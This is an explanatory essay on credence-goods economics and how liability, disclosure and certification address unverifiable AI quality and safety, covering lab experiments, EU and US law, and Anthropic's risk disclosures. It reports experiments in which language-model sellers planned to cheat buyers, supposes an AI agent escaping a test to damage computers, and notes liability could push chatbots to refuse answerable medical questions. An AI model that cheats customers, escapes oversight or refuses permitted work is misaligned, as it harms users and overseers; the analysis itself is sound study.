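# Liability, disclosure, certification and verification as remedies for unverifiable AI quality and safety

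## Why buyers cannot judge quality, and which remedies work in theory and in the laboratory

A credence good is a product or service whose quality, or fitness for the buyer's need, the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Much of what AI companies sell is a credence good, and so are most of their statements about how safe their systems are. Economists have studied such markets for about fifty years, mostly with mechanics and doctors in mind. They have considered four remedies: holding the seller liable for bad work, letting the buyer see what the seller delivered, letting sellers build reputations, and having a third party certify sellers. Liability works well both in theory and in experiments, while letting the buyer see what the seller delivered works well mainly in theory.

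### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying (a shirt), from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them (a bottle of wine). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which a buyer cannot judge even after using them, or can judge only at great expense.

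*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of credence good. After a car repair, the driver can tell whether the car runs, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment, and often not even which of the two the garage carried out. With organic food, the shopper knows what she wants but cannot tell, either by taste or from anything that happens to her later, whether the farmer used pesticides.

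AI services mostly resemble the car repair. A small business that asks a chatbot to draft a lease will find out, more or less, whether the lease does its job, but not whether the work required the provider's most expensive model or whether a cheap one would have done. Safety claims mostly resemble the organic food. When a developer says that it tested a model for help with building weapons and found little, or that it guards the model's files against theft, the customer knows she wants the claim to be true but cannot tell from daily use whether it is.

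AI is not exactly like car repair. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, note that a fluent answer may contain invented citations and that a program may fail only in rare cases, so a user can miss the failure or discover it after acting on the answer. They also observe that an AI platform may not tailor its treatment to each customer the way a mechanic does. A provider that chooses which model answers each question, and how long it works, is more like a mechanic.

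Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways a dishonest expert can cheat a buyer. Undertreatment means delivering less than the buyer needs, as when an AI provider sends a tricky question about drug interactions to a small, cheap model, which returns a confident but wrong answer. Overtreatment means delivering more than the buyer needs, at a cost greater than the added benefit. For example, the provider has its largest model reason for several minutes about a request to reformat a list of dates, and charges for the time. Overcharging means billing for more than the seller delivered, as when the provider uses a small model but bills at the large model's price. At first, overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, but it does further damage when buyers who fear it stop buying.

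All of this is common in human markets. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) collects field studies that used undercover customers. In one, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In a study of taxis, about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour and 11% asked for too high a fare for the distance driven. In a study of garages, more than half of the repairs made for undercover customers were unnecessary.

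### Lemons and signals

The harm reaches past the customers who get cheated. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can wipe out a market in which every single trade would have made both sides better off. (The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining his Nobel prize, ranked the article as probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.)

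Akerlof's example is used cars. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers see only the price. At any price *p* up to 2, owners keep cars better than *p*, so the cars for sale have an average quality of *p*/2. A buyer values the average car at 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, for example, average quality is 0.5 and a buyer would pay only 0.75. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, average quality falls to 0.375, and a buyer would pay only about 0.56. At prices above 2, every car is for sale, but a buyer values the average car at only 1.5. So no trade happens at any price. Economists call this adverse selection: good sellers leave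 because buyers cannot tell good from bad and pay only for average quality.

The market collapses because owners know more about quality than buyers do. If owners knew no more than buyers, each car would have an expected quality of 1, owners would sell for 1, buyers would pay up to 1.5, and the trade would go ahead. This matters somewhat for AI, because developers are often unsure themselves how a model will behave. To the extent that they do not know, their willingness to sell is not evidence that the product is bad. That does little to help a buyer who wants a safe system and not just a fair price for an uncertain one.

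Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees move the risk to the seller. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not coming back, and hotel and restaurant chains do the same for travellers who do not know the town. Licences and diplomas certify that a doctor or a barber has reached some level of skill. Used cars, though, are closer to experience goods, since owners learn a good deal about them by driving. Guarantees, brands and chains all depend on buyers learning about quality after the purchase, because customers have to notice a failure to claim for it or stay away next time, and the buyer of a credence good may never notice one.

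A good seller might also prove its quality by doing something that a bad seller would not find worth copying. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for job applicants. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart at the time of hiring. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. In this example it teaches nothing of use on the job. Now let employers pay 2 to anyone who has at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else:

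- A less productive applicant gets 2 − *y\** with the education and 1 without it, and so skips it if *y\** is greater than 1.
- A more productive applicant gets 2 − *y\**/2 with it and 1 without it, and so acquires it if *y\** is less than 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employers' beliefs turn out to be right.

Signalling can sort workers perfectly and still leave all of them worse off. A threshold of 1.9 sorts no better than one of 1.1 and costs more. If the two types are equally common and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1, and the more productive keep 2 − *y\**/2 after the cost of the signal. Both amounts are below 1.5 for every threshold that separates the two types.

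Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone acquires the signal and it conveys nothing, which is the more worrying result for certificates and safety badges. Suppose there are equal numbers of each type of worker, and employers set an education requirement below 0.5, paying 1.5 to workers who meet it and 1 to those who do not. Everyone meets it, the average worker is worth 1.5, and employers never see evidence against their beliefs. A badge that careless developers could get as easily as careful ones would also convey nothing, however many companies displayed it. Spence's employers at least learn how productive each person is some time after hiring, and they revise their beliefs. Buyers of credence goods get that correction only in part or not at all, so an empty signal could plausibly last longer among them.

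### Liability and verifiability on paper

Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their article with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. A driver who has the old part knows that the garage replaced something. Economists call this verifiability, meaning that the buyer can see what the seller delivered, though not whether the buyer needed it. Verifiability rules out overcharging. Liability, in these models, makes it impossible for the seller to deliver too little (undertreatment) but leaves the seller free to overcharge.

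In theory either one is enough. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory game. A buyer needs high quality with probability 0.5 and low quality otherwise, and does not know which. Sufficient quality is worth 10 to the buyer and insufficient quality is worth nothing. Low quality costs the seller 2 and high quality costs 6. The seller posts a whole-number price for each quality, and the buyer sees the prices and decides whether to enter. If the buyer enters, the seller then learns what the buyer needs, delivers one of the two qualities and charges one of the two prices. If the buyer stays out, each side gets 1.6.

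With no institution in place, a selfish seller always delivers low quality, at a cost of 2, and always charges the high price. The buyer foresees this. Low quality solves the problem half the time, so trading is worth 5 minus the price to the buyer. That exceeds the 1.6 each side gets from not trading only if the price is 3 or less. At a price of 3, the seller earns 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than 1.6. No price suits both sides, so the market shuts down, even though honest trade would give the pair 10 − 4 = 6 points in total, compared with 3.2 from not trading.

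With liability, the buyer is sure of getting the 10. The seller still charges the high price every time because the buyer cannot see what the seller did, and the buyer foresees that too. Entering is now worth 10 minus the high price, so the buyer accepts a high price of up to 8. The seller delivers exactly the quality the buyer needs, because giving high quality to someone who needs low costs 4 more and brings in no extra revenue. The seller's average cost is 4, which leaves a profit of 4. Overcharging continues but wastes nothing, and the buyer in effect pays a flat fee of 8 to have the problem solved.

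With verifiability, the seller has to charge the price of the quality actually delivered, so which quality is more profitable depends on the gap between the two prices. If the gap is smaller than the cost difference of 4, low quality is more profitable and the seller undertreats. A buyer will then enter only if the low price is 3 or less, which leaves the seller at most 1. If the gap is larger than 4, high quality is more profitable and the seller overtreats. The buyer will then pay up to 8 for high quality, which costs the seller 6, so the seller makes at most 2. If the gap is exactly 4, the seller earns the same either way and has no reason to cheat. The best such pair for the seller is 6 and 10. The buyer pays 8 on average and keeps 2, and the seller makes 4 on every sale. These are equal-markup prices, and a seller who thinks the problem through should choose them, because buyers can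 trust them and they earn the seller more than any other prices buyers would accept.

According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, the general result requires customers to be alike and, after a diagnosis, to be more or less committed to having the same expert do the work. AI users are not alike, so even in theory the result may carry over only in part.

### The experiment

Dulleck and colleagues then ran this market with 936 undergraduates, who played 16 rounds and earned 14 euros on average. Each group had four sellers and four buyers. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of having or not having liability, verifiability, reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before) and competition (buyers could choose among the four sellers). Buyers learned their earnings after each round, so they could tell whether the quality had been sufficient.

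The results for the four conditions without reputation or competition are below. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players obtained, so 0 means they did no better than if they had stayed out of the market.

| | Neither | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Undertreatment | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
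| Overtreatment | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Average price paid | 7.08 | 7.77 | 6.44 | 7.46 |
| Buyer's average profit | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Theory predicted that the market would shut down without any safeguard, but it did not. Some sellers were honest, and 27% of those in that condition gave every buyer the right quality in all 16 rounds. Buyers still earned only 1.00 on average, when they could have had 1.6 by not trading, and trade gradually declined as they learned this. Under liability, the results, including the price, matched the predictions almost exactly. Buyers paid more than they did without a safeguard but were still twice as well off.

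Verifiability failed completely. The simplest reason is that sellers posted the equal-markup prices that would have removed the temptation to cheat in only about 4% of cases. The most common pair was 6 for low quality and 8 for high quality. It looks fair because, if the seller is honest, the average price is 7 and buyer and seller each gain 3. But the seller makes 4 on low quality and only 2 on high quality, and so has an incentive to undertreat. About 95% of the prices posted under verifiability created this incentive.

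Better pricing might not have solved the problem, because sellers overtreated in 40% of cases even when they posted equal-markup prices. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to sellers who care how their earnings compare with the buyer's. The most common equal-markup prices were 4 and 8, which earn the seller 2 whichever quality they deliver. A buyer who needs low quality earns 6 if the seller delivers it, but only 2, the same as the seller, if the seller delivers high quality instead. Since sellers earn the same either way, even slight envy may be enough to make them overtreat. Liability is more robust because the only waste it still allows is overtreatment, which costs the seller money without changing what the buyer gets.

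Reputation was also disappointing. When buyers could recognise past sellers, with no other safeguard in place, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment did not fall (it was 53% without reputation and 56% with it). Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may make buyers too trusting. Steffen Huck and co-authors had earlier found large benefits from reputation in a similar game, but with experience goods, where the buyer always detects cheating. In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, a buyer who happened to need low quality learned nothing about the seller's honesty. The form of reputation tested was also weak, because buyers knew only their own history with a seller. The experiment does not show whether public records of how other buyers had fared would work better.

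Competition cut prices by about two points and increased trade. With no other safeguard, trade rose to 73%, and to 85% when buyers could also recognise sellers, but sellers cheated about as often as before and efficiency stayed at 0.13 and 0.14. Competition helped somewhat where buyers could see what they got. Efficiency there rose from 0.16 to 0.34, and to 0.46 with reputation as well, still far below what liability achieved alone. Combining competition with liability gave some of the best results, with efficiency of 0.92 and 0.96 and nearly all the gains going to buyers. Sellers in those markets earned less than they would have by staying out, so they might not have kept supplying for long outside a laboratory.

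Zhang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for AI with a different model. Two firms each choose between a reliable AI system and an unreliable one, and the reliable one is slower and costs more. A firm can buy a truthful certificate, but only a fraction *λ* of users understand it. If reliability is worth *v* to a user and slowness reduces the system's value by *ℓ*, the average user perceives an advantage of *λv* − *ℓ*. If *v* is 10, *ℓ* is 3 and one user in five understands the certificate, the perceived advantage is 2 − 3 = −1, so the better product looks worse. Over a range of development costs, both firms sell the unreliable system, although users and firms together would gain if one firm switched to the reliable one. Better certification helps by raising *λ*. A minimum standard removes the unreliable system everywhere, including from uses where it would have been fine. Liability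 makes the unreliable system more expensive to sell whether or not users understand the certificate, which seems to be its main advantage in a market where many do not.

It is less clear how widely the laboratory result applies. Buyers in the experimental market could at least see the outcome, as they can with car repairs, so the result is much better evidence about AI services than about safety claims. The experiment also understates overtreatment, which seems to be the main problem in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues give several reasons for the difference: outsiders often set medical prices, insurers often pay them, and diagnosis outside the laboratory is uncertain. A seller who is unsure what the buyer needs, and who can be sued for providing too little, has good reason to provide more than is necessary.

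The largest gap, though, is between liability in the experiment and liability in court. The experiment's software prevented sellers from delivering too little, whereas real liability law makes the seller pay afterwards, if a claim succeeds. A court needs evidence of the outcome, which Dulleck and colleagues concede can be very hard to obtain. For example, a patient may struggle to prove that the pain is still there. The outcome may also depend on how the customer used the product.

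## Liability for harm caused by AI

Liability also keeps markets from collapsing when AI agents do the trading. Two recent studies reran the 2011 credence-goods experiment with language models in place of students. Without liability, most of the one-round markets collapsed, and AI sellers with no stated objective usually planned to cheat. As in 2011, however, sellers could not break the liability rule. Under actual law, a developer pays only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the developer and proves the case, and if the developer has the money.

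### Markets with AI traders

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had four AI sellers and four AI buyers, all running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trade for one round. The values and costs matched the 2011 experiment, except that a seller without customers earned nothing. Sellers recorded in advance what they would deliver to each buyer and what they would charge, so their plans were visible even when nobody bought. Some sellers had no stated objective. Others had instructions to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between buyer and seller, or to maximise their joint payoff with the buyer.

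Erlei ran 40 markets for each combination of instruction and rule. No buyer approached a seller in the 320 markets without liability, but every buyer did in the 160 markets with it.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running 50 markets per combination. The table shows the share of buyers who traded.

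| Sellers' instruction | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Own payoff | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fairness | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Joint payoff | almost 100% | 100% | 100% |

Joint-payoff sellers attracted buyers without any safeguard and almost always treated them honestly. But they charged about 2 for low quality and 6 for high quality, at or below the cost of supplying each, and on average they lost money, which no company could sustain. Claude sellers with the same instruction also planned to be honest, but buyers could not see the instruction and stayed away.

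The other exception, sellers with no objective under verifiability, was bad for buyers. These sellers charged about 4 for low quality and 7 for high quality, so low quality was more profitable and they delivered it. A buyer therefore gained 5 − 4 = 1 from trading, less than the 1.6 available from staying out. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff posted the equal-markup prices that theory recommends (5 and 9), but buyers rightly avoided them, since these sellers planned to cheat anyway.

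Erlei and Meub also ran markets of 16 rounds, without a liability condition. Prices fell and most buyers entered, but sellers with no objective or a selfish one still cheated almost universally. Letting buyers recognise past sellers had inconsistent effects. With no other safeguard, it raised the four buyers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when sellers had no objective, but cut them from $160 to $55 when sellers were selfish. The buyers, who would have earned $102 by staying out throughout, seem to have considered little besides price.

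These results are a poor measure of how dishonest deployed AI agents are. Outside the liability condition, sellers were told that they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem and that they should find a strategy for the game, which may have nudged even the "default" sellers towards cheating. Newer models may also behave differently. The effect of liability is more convincing, because it held for both models and under every instruction.

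Erlei also tested human buyers. With no safeguard, 66% approached human sellers, but 44% to 50% approached AI sellers. With liability, about 78% traded, whether the seller was human or AI.

In a further experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI agent, and most did. When sellers chose the agent's objective, 80% of buyers traded if they could see the choice, compared with 66% if they could not. Disclosure also raised the markets' income from 52% to 74% of the maximum possible. The share of choices that went to selfish agents fell from 53% to 11%, and the share that went to joint-payoff agents rose from 20% to 58%. When every agent was selfish, disclosure cut participation from 70% to 56% but raised buyers' average earnings from 1.2 to 2.1.

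Disclosure of objectives therefore looks like a promising partial substitute for liability. A major limitation is that Erlei's buyers could rely on the experimenter to tell the truth about the objective, whereas a company's statement that its agent puts the customer first is another credence claim, which buyers can't easily verify even after purchase.

### What a developer expects to pay

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution reduces expected harm by 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so it is worth taking. A developer that was certain to pay for all the harm from an accident would take it.

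Now suppose the developer can afford the full $10 billion but victims win compensation in only 40% of such accidents. The precaution then saves the developer $40 million in expected damages but costs $50 million, so the developer does not take it. The chance of having to pay would need to be above 50%. That is hard to reach because the probabilities of noticing, tracing and proving the harm multiply. If each is 75%, the developer pays in only 42% of cases.

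Companies have reasons other than liability to be careful. An accident on this scale would drive away customers and invite regulation, and employees presumably do not want to cause one. Damages only need to add the incentive that these motives fail to provide. But the fear of losing customers is weakest where customers cannot judge quality.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes several of these steps easier. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive now expressly counts software as a product. According to its introductory recitals, this includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. A manufacturer cannot use its terms of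 service to avoid liability.

However, liability under the directive is narrower than in the economic model. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the recitals distinguish this from fitness for use. An AI provider that drafts a poor lease with a cheap model has undertreated its customer, but has probably not sold a defective product in this sense.

The directive also limits who can claim and for what damage. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss is not covered, so the client who loses money on the lease would have to rely on contract law or some other national rule. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the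 losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not make a seller of such an agent pay for the lost money.

It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as part of the product. The recitals class AI systems as products but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *Krone*, that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed dangerously wrong health advice. A developer could argue that a wrong answer about drug doses is the same kind of information. The claimant could reply that the newspaper only printed the advice, whereas the AI system generated the answer and the developer designed the system. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but courts will have to settle the question.

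The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. An AI system already on sale can come under the new rules if the developer substantially modifies it, including through an update.

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. By about August, three of the 27 had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more had draft laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that Germany's Bundestag would vote on its law on 8 October, and a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that it passed. Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's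 *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a state has written the directive into national law, a person generally cannot sue a private company under it.

### Noticing the harm and tracing it

Someone who falls ill after taking bad advice from a chatbot may blame the illness, the medicine or bad luck, and a person who never connects the harm to the chatbot will not bring a claim. The directive gives some help to people who make the connection late, because its three-year limit for bringing a claim starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

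The harms people worry about most, such as a $10 billion accident, would be impossible to miss, so liability may work better for them than for thousands of slightly wrong answers. But even when the harm is obvious, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. The victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent will know that something broke into their systems, but may have no idea whose model the agent ran on.

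Where the victim does know which product caused the harm, the directive makes it fairly easy to find someone to sue. If a company builds another firm's defective model into its app, an injured person can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the importer is also liable. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a hacker was involved, if a defect contributed to the damage. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells takes on the liability.

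A more serious gap concerns harm during testing. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who pays for damage a system causes before it goes on sale. A manufacturer is exempt from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an agent escaped from a test outside the EU and damaged somebody's computer in Europe, its manufacturer would probably be exempt.

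### Proving the case

In an ordinary claim, the developer holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document.

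Article 10 shifts some of the burden of proof. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

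The most important provision for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under the recitals, the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Still, if the presumptions raised the chance of having to pay from 40% to 60% in the earlier example, the precaution would save the developer $60 million, so the developer would take it.

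The developer also has a defence if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the developer's control. Developers have an obvious reason to invoke it, because nobody can fully predict what a large model will do. But the recitals would keep a manufacturer liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Models are also widely known to invent facts and sometimes ignore instructions, even if nobody could foresee a particular case. The scope of the defence will depend on whether courts define the defect as the general tendency or the specific failure. Member states may also restrict the defence. Finland will exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany will keep it for most products.

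When harm from AI is easier to prove in court, a developer that can be sued for an unsafe answer but not for an unhelpful one has more reason to make its chatbot refuse medical questions that it could have answered well.

### Paying for it

Even a developer that is sure to lose in court cannot pay more than it has. If a developer with $3 billion in assets cuts the chance of the same $10 billion accident by one percentage point, it saves 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million, so it will not spend $50 million to do so. If victims also win only 40% of the time, the saving falls to $12 million. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that companies in this position take too little care, engage too much in risky activities and have less reason to buy insurance. Very large AI developers could pay for a $10 billion accident, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions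 of people.

Higher damages help only when the company can pay them. If a solvent developer pays in 40% of cases, multiplying damages by 2.5 restores its expected liability to the full $100 million. Multiplying damages of $10 billion does not change the incentive of a company with $3 billion, because the original damages would already take everything it has.

To get around this, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that a company can pay for, when those accidents reveal a risk of something much worse. Suppose the precaution also cuts the chance of a $20 million accident from 10% to 5%. Ordinary compensation would add only $1 million to the $30 million that the smaller developer saves. If a court added $400 million in punitive damages for each such accident, the precaution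 would save the developer another 5% of that, or $20 million. This would bring the total to $51 million, just enough to make the developer take the precaution.

Weil's proposal depends on small accidents happening first and on courts recognising what those accidents reveal. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in this example is 20 times the compensation. Legislation could relax the conduct requirement more easily than the constitutional limit.

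Compulsory insurance is the more familiar answer, and Weil supports it too. If the smaller developer had to carry $10 billion of cover and those accident risks were annual, an insurer that expected to pay every valid claim would need to charge about $200 million a year, or $100 million with the precaution in place. The developer would take the precaution to save $100 million in premiums. But this works only if the insurer can check that the precaution has been taken. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the developer has less incentive to take the precaution than it would uninsured, when doing so would save it $30 million. Shavell reached the same general conclusion in 2005. Insurance therefore moves the problem of judging safety from the buyer to the insurer, which at least has the money and the motive to investigate.

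The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. A law requiring cover that no insurer would sell would in effect ban the activity. The EU directive does not require insurance; it only requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

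### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI. It could also have covered losses that the product rules leave out, including financial loss and discrimination where national law already allowed such claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

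The idea came back in October 2026, when Jahangir and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a week later the centrist groups that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were openly split. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member, mocking the idea that liability threatens innovation.

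The best argument for waiting to pass another law is that no court has yet decided a case under the new product rules, so nobody knows how much of the problem they will solve. Another law would also add legal costs, which small developers would find hardest to bear. But the directive's text already shows some gaps. It gives no claim to a company whose network an AI agent has damaged, or to a customer who has lost only money, so better evidence rules will not help either of them get compensation.

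### Lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no equivalent directive, and judges are applying state law to AI case by case. The best-known case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had talked with chatbots on the Character.AI app for months before he killed himself in 2024. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product.

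In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. She also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, but not about ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction is close to the one European courts will have to draw between product and information, and it may be just as hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, but a tendency to keep a distressed teenager talking could count as either a feature of the app or expression in the conversation.

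The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, so neither a jury nor an appeals court decided these questions. A settlement costs the developer money, which may deter other developers. But it leaves later victims without a binding precedent and keeps much of the evidence out of public view, which makes the next case harder to prove.

Congress could settle part of the matter by passing the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), this discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If "third parties" includes businesses, a company could sue the developer of a runaway agent that damaged its systems, which it could not do under the EU directive.

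## Disclosure, reputation and certification

Liability can make a seller careful even if its customers understand nothing about the product. Disclosure, reputation and certification inform buyers and rely on them to reward the better seller. Disclosure works only if the statements are true and buyers can understand them, and reputation works only if somebody notices and records failures. Certification requires a certifier that can measure what buyers care about and gains nothing from a generous verdict. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

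### Why silence should reveal bad quality

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under some conditions, sellers will disclose their quality without being legally required to. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and a seller can either prove its quality for free or stay silent. If buyers expected silent sellers to average 50, every seller above 50 would disclose. The remaining silent sellers would then average 25, so every seller above 25 would disclose too, and so on until every seller except the very worst had reason to disclose.

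The argument assumes that sellers cannot lie, that disclosure is cheap, and that buyers understand what sellers disclose and what silence means. It still largely holds if disclosure has a modest cost. If proving quality costs 10, sellers with quality below 20 stay silent, and buyers correctly expect their quality to average about 10. Naive buyers are a bigger problem. In a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), participants with low scores often withheld them, and the participants guessing those scores overestimated them.

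Voluntary disclosure also works only if sellers know the quality of their own products. A developer that never tests whether its model helps with cyberattacks has no result to disclose, and outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped the test or is hiding a bad result. Voluntary disclosure therefore gives developers some reason not to test.

### Model cards, system cards and the transparency index

A fixed format for disclosure makes gaps easier to see. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a "model card", a page or two that describes a model's intended uses and limits and breaks down its test results by group. Their sample card for a smile detector showed a higher rate of false positives for older men than for other people. Developers who adopted the format often skipped the awkward sections. Weixin Liang and colleagues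 examined 32,111 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2024 and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

System cards for the largest models contain far more. The one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an outside assessment by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR drew on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. Hardly any customers will read that much, so in practice disclosure on this scale reaches them only through specialists and journalists.

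The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the researchers also changed the criteria. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. If buyers treated nondisclosure as a bad sign, the lowest-scoring companies would have had a strong reason to disclose more. The index measures openness, not safety, so IBM's score does not mean its models are the safest.

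### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report is a good test of whether disclosures are true in the sense the theory requires. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of the report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

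METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR also read the private version, in which Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the acceleration might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models.

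The public sentence may have been literally true. A reader who applied Grossman and Milgrom's argument would have assumed the least favourable number the sentence allowed, about 1.99, and been nearly right. To do so, the reader would have needed to know why the number 2 mattered.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, and it undermines the inference that a company withholds evidence because the evidence is unfavorable. A company with reassuring evidence might also redact it if competitors could use it.

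### Signals and cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if making it costs the same whether or not it is true, as with a promise to put safety first. A disclosure is a signal in Spence's sense only if it costs a careless developer more than a careful one. Laws against false statements can turn some cheap talk into signals. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue.

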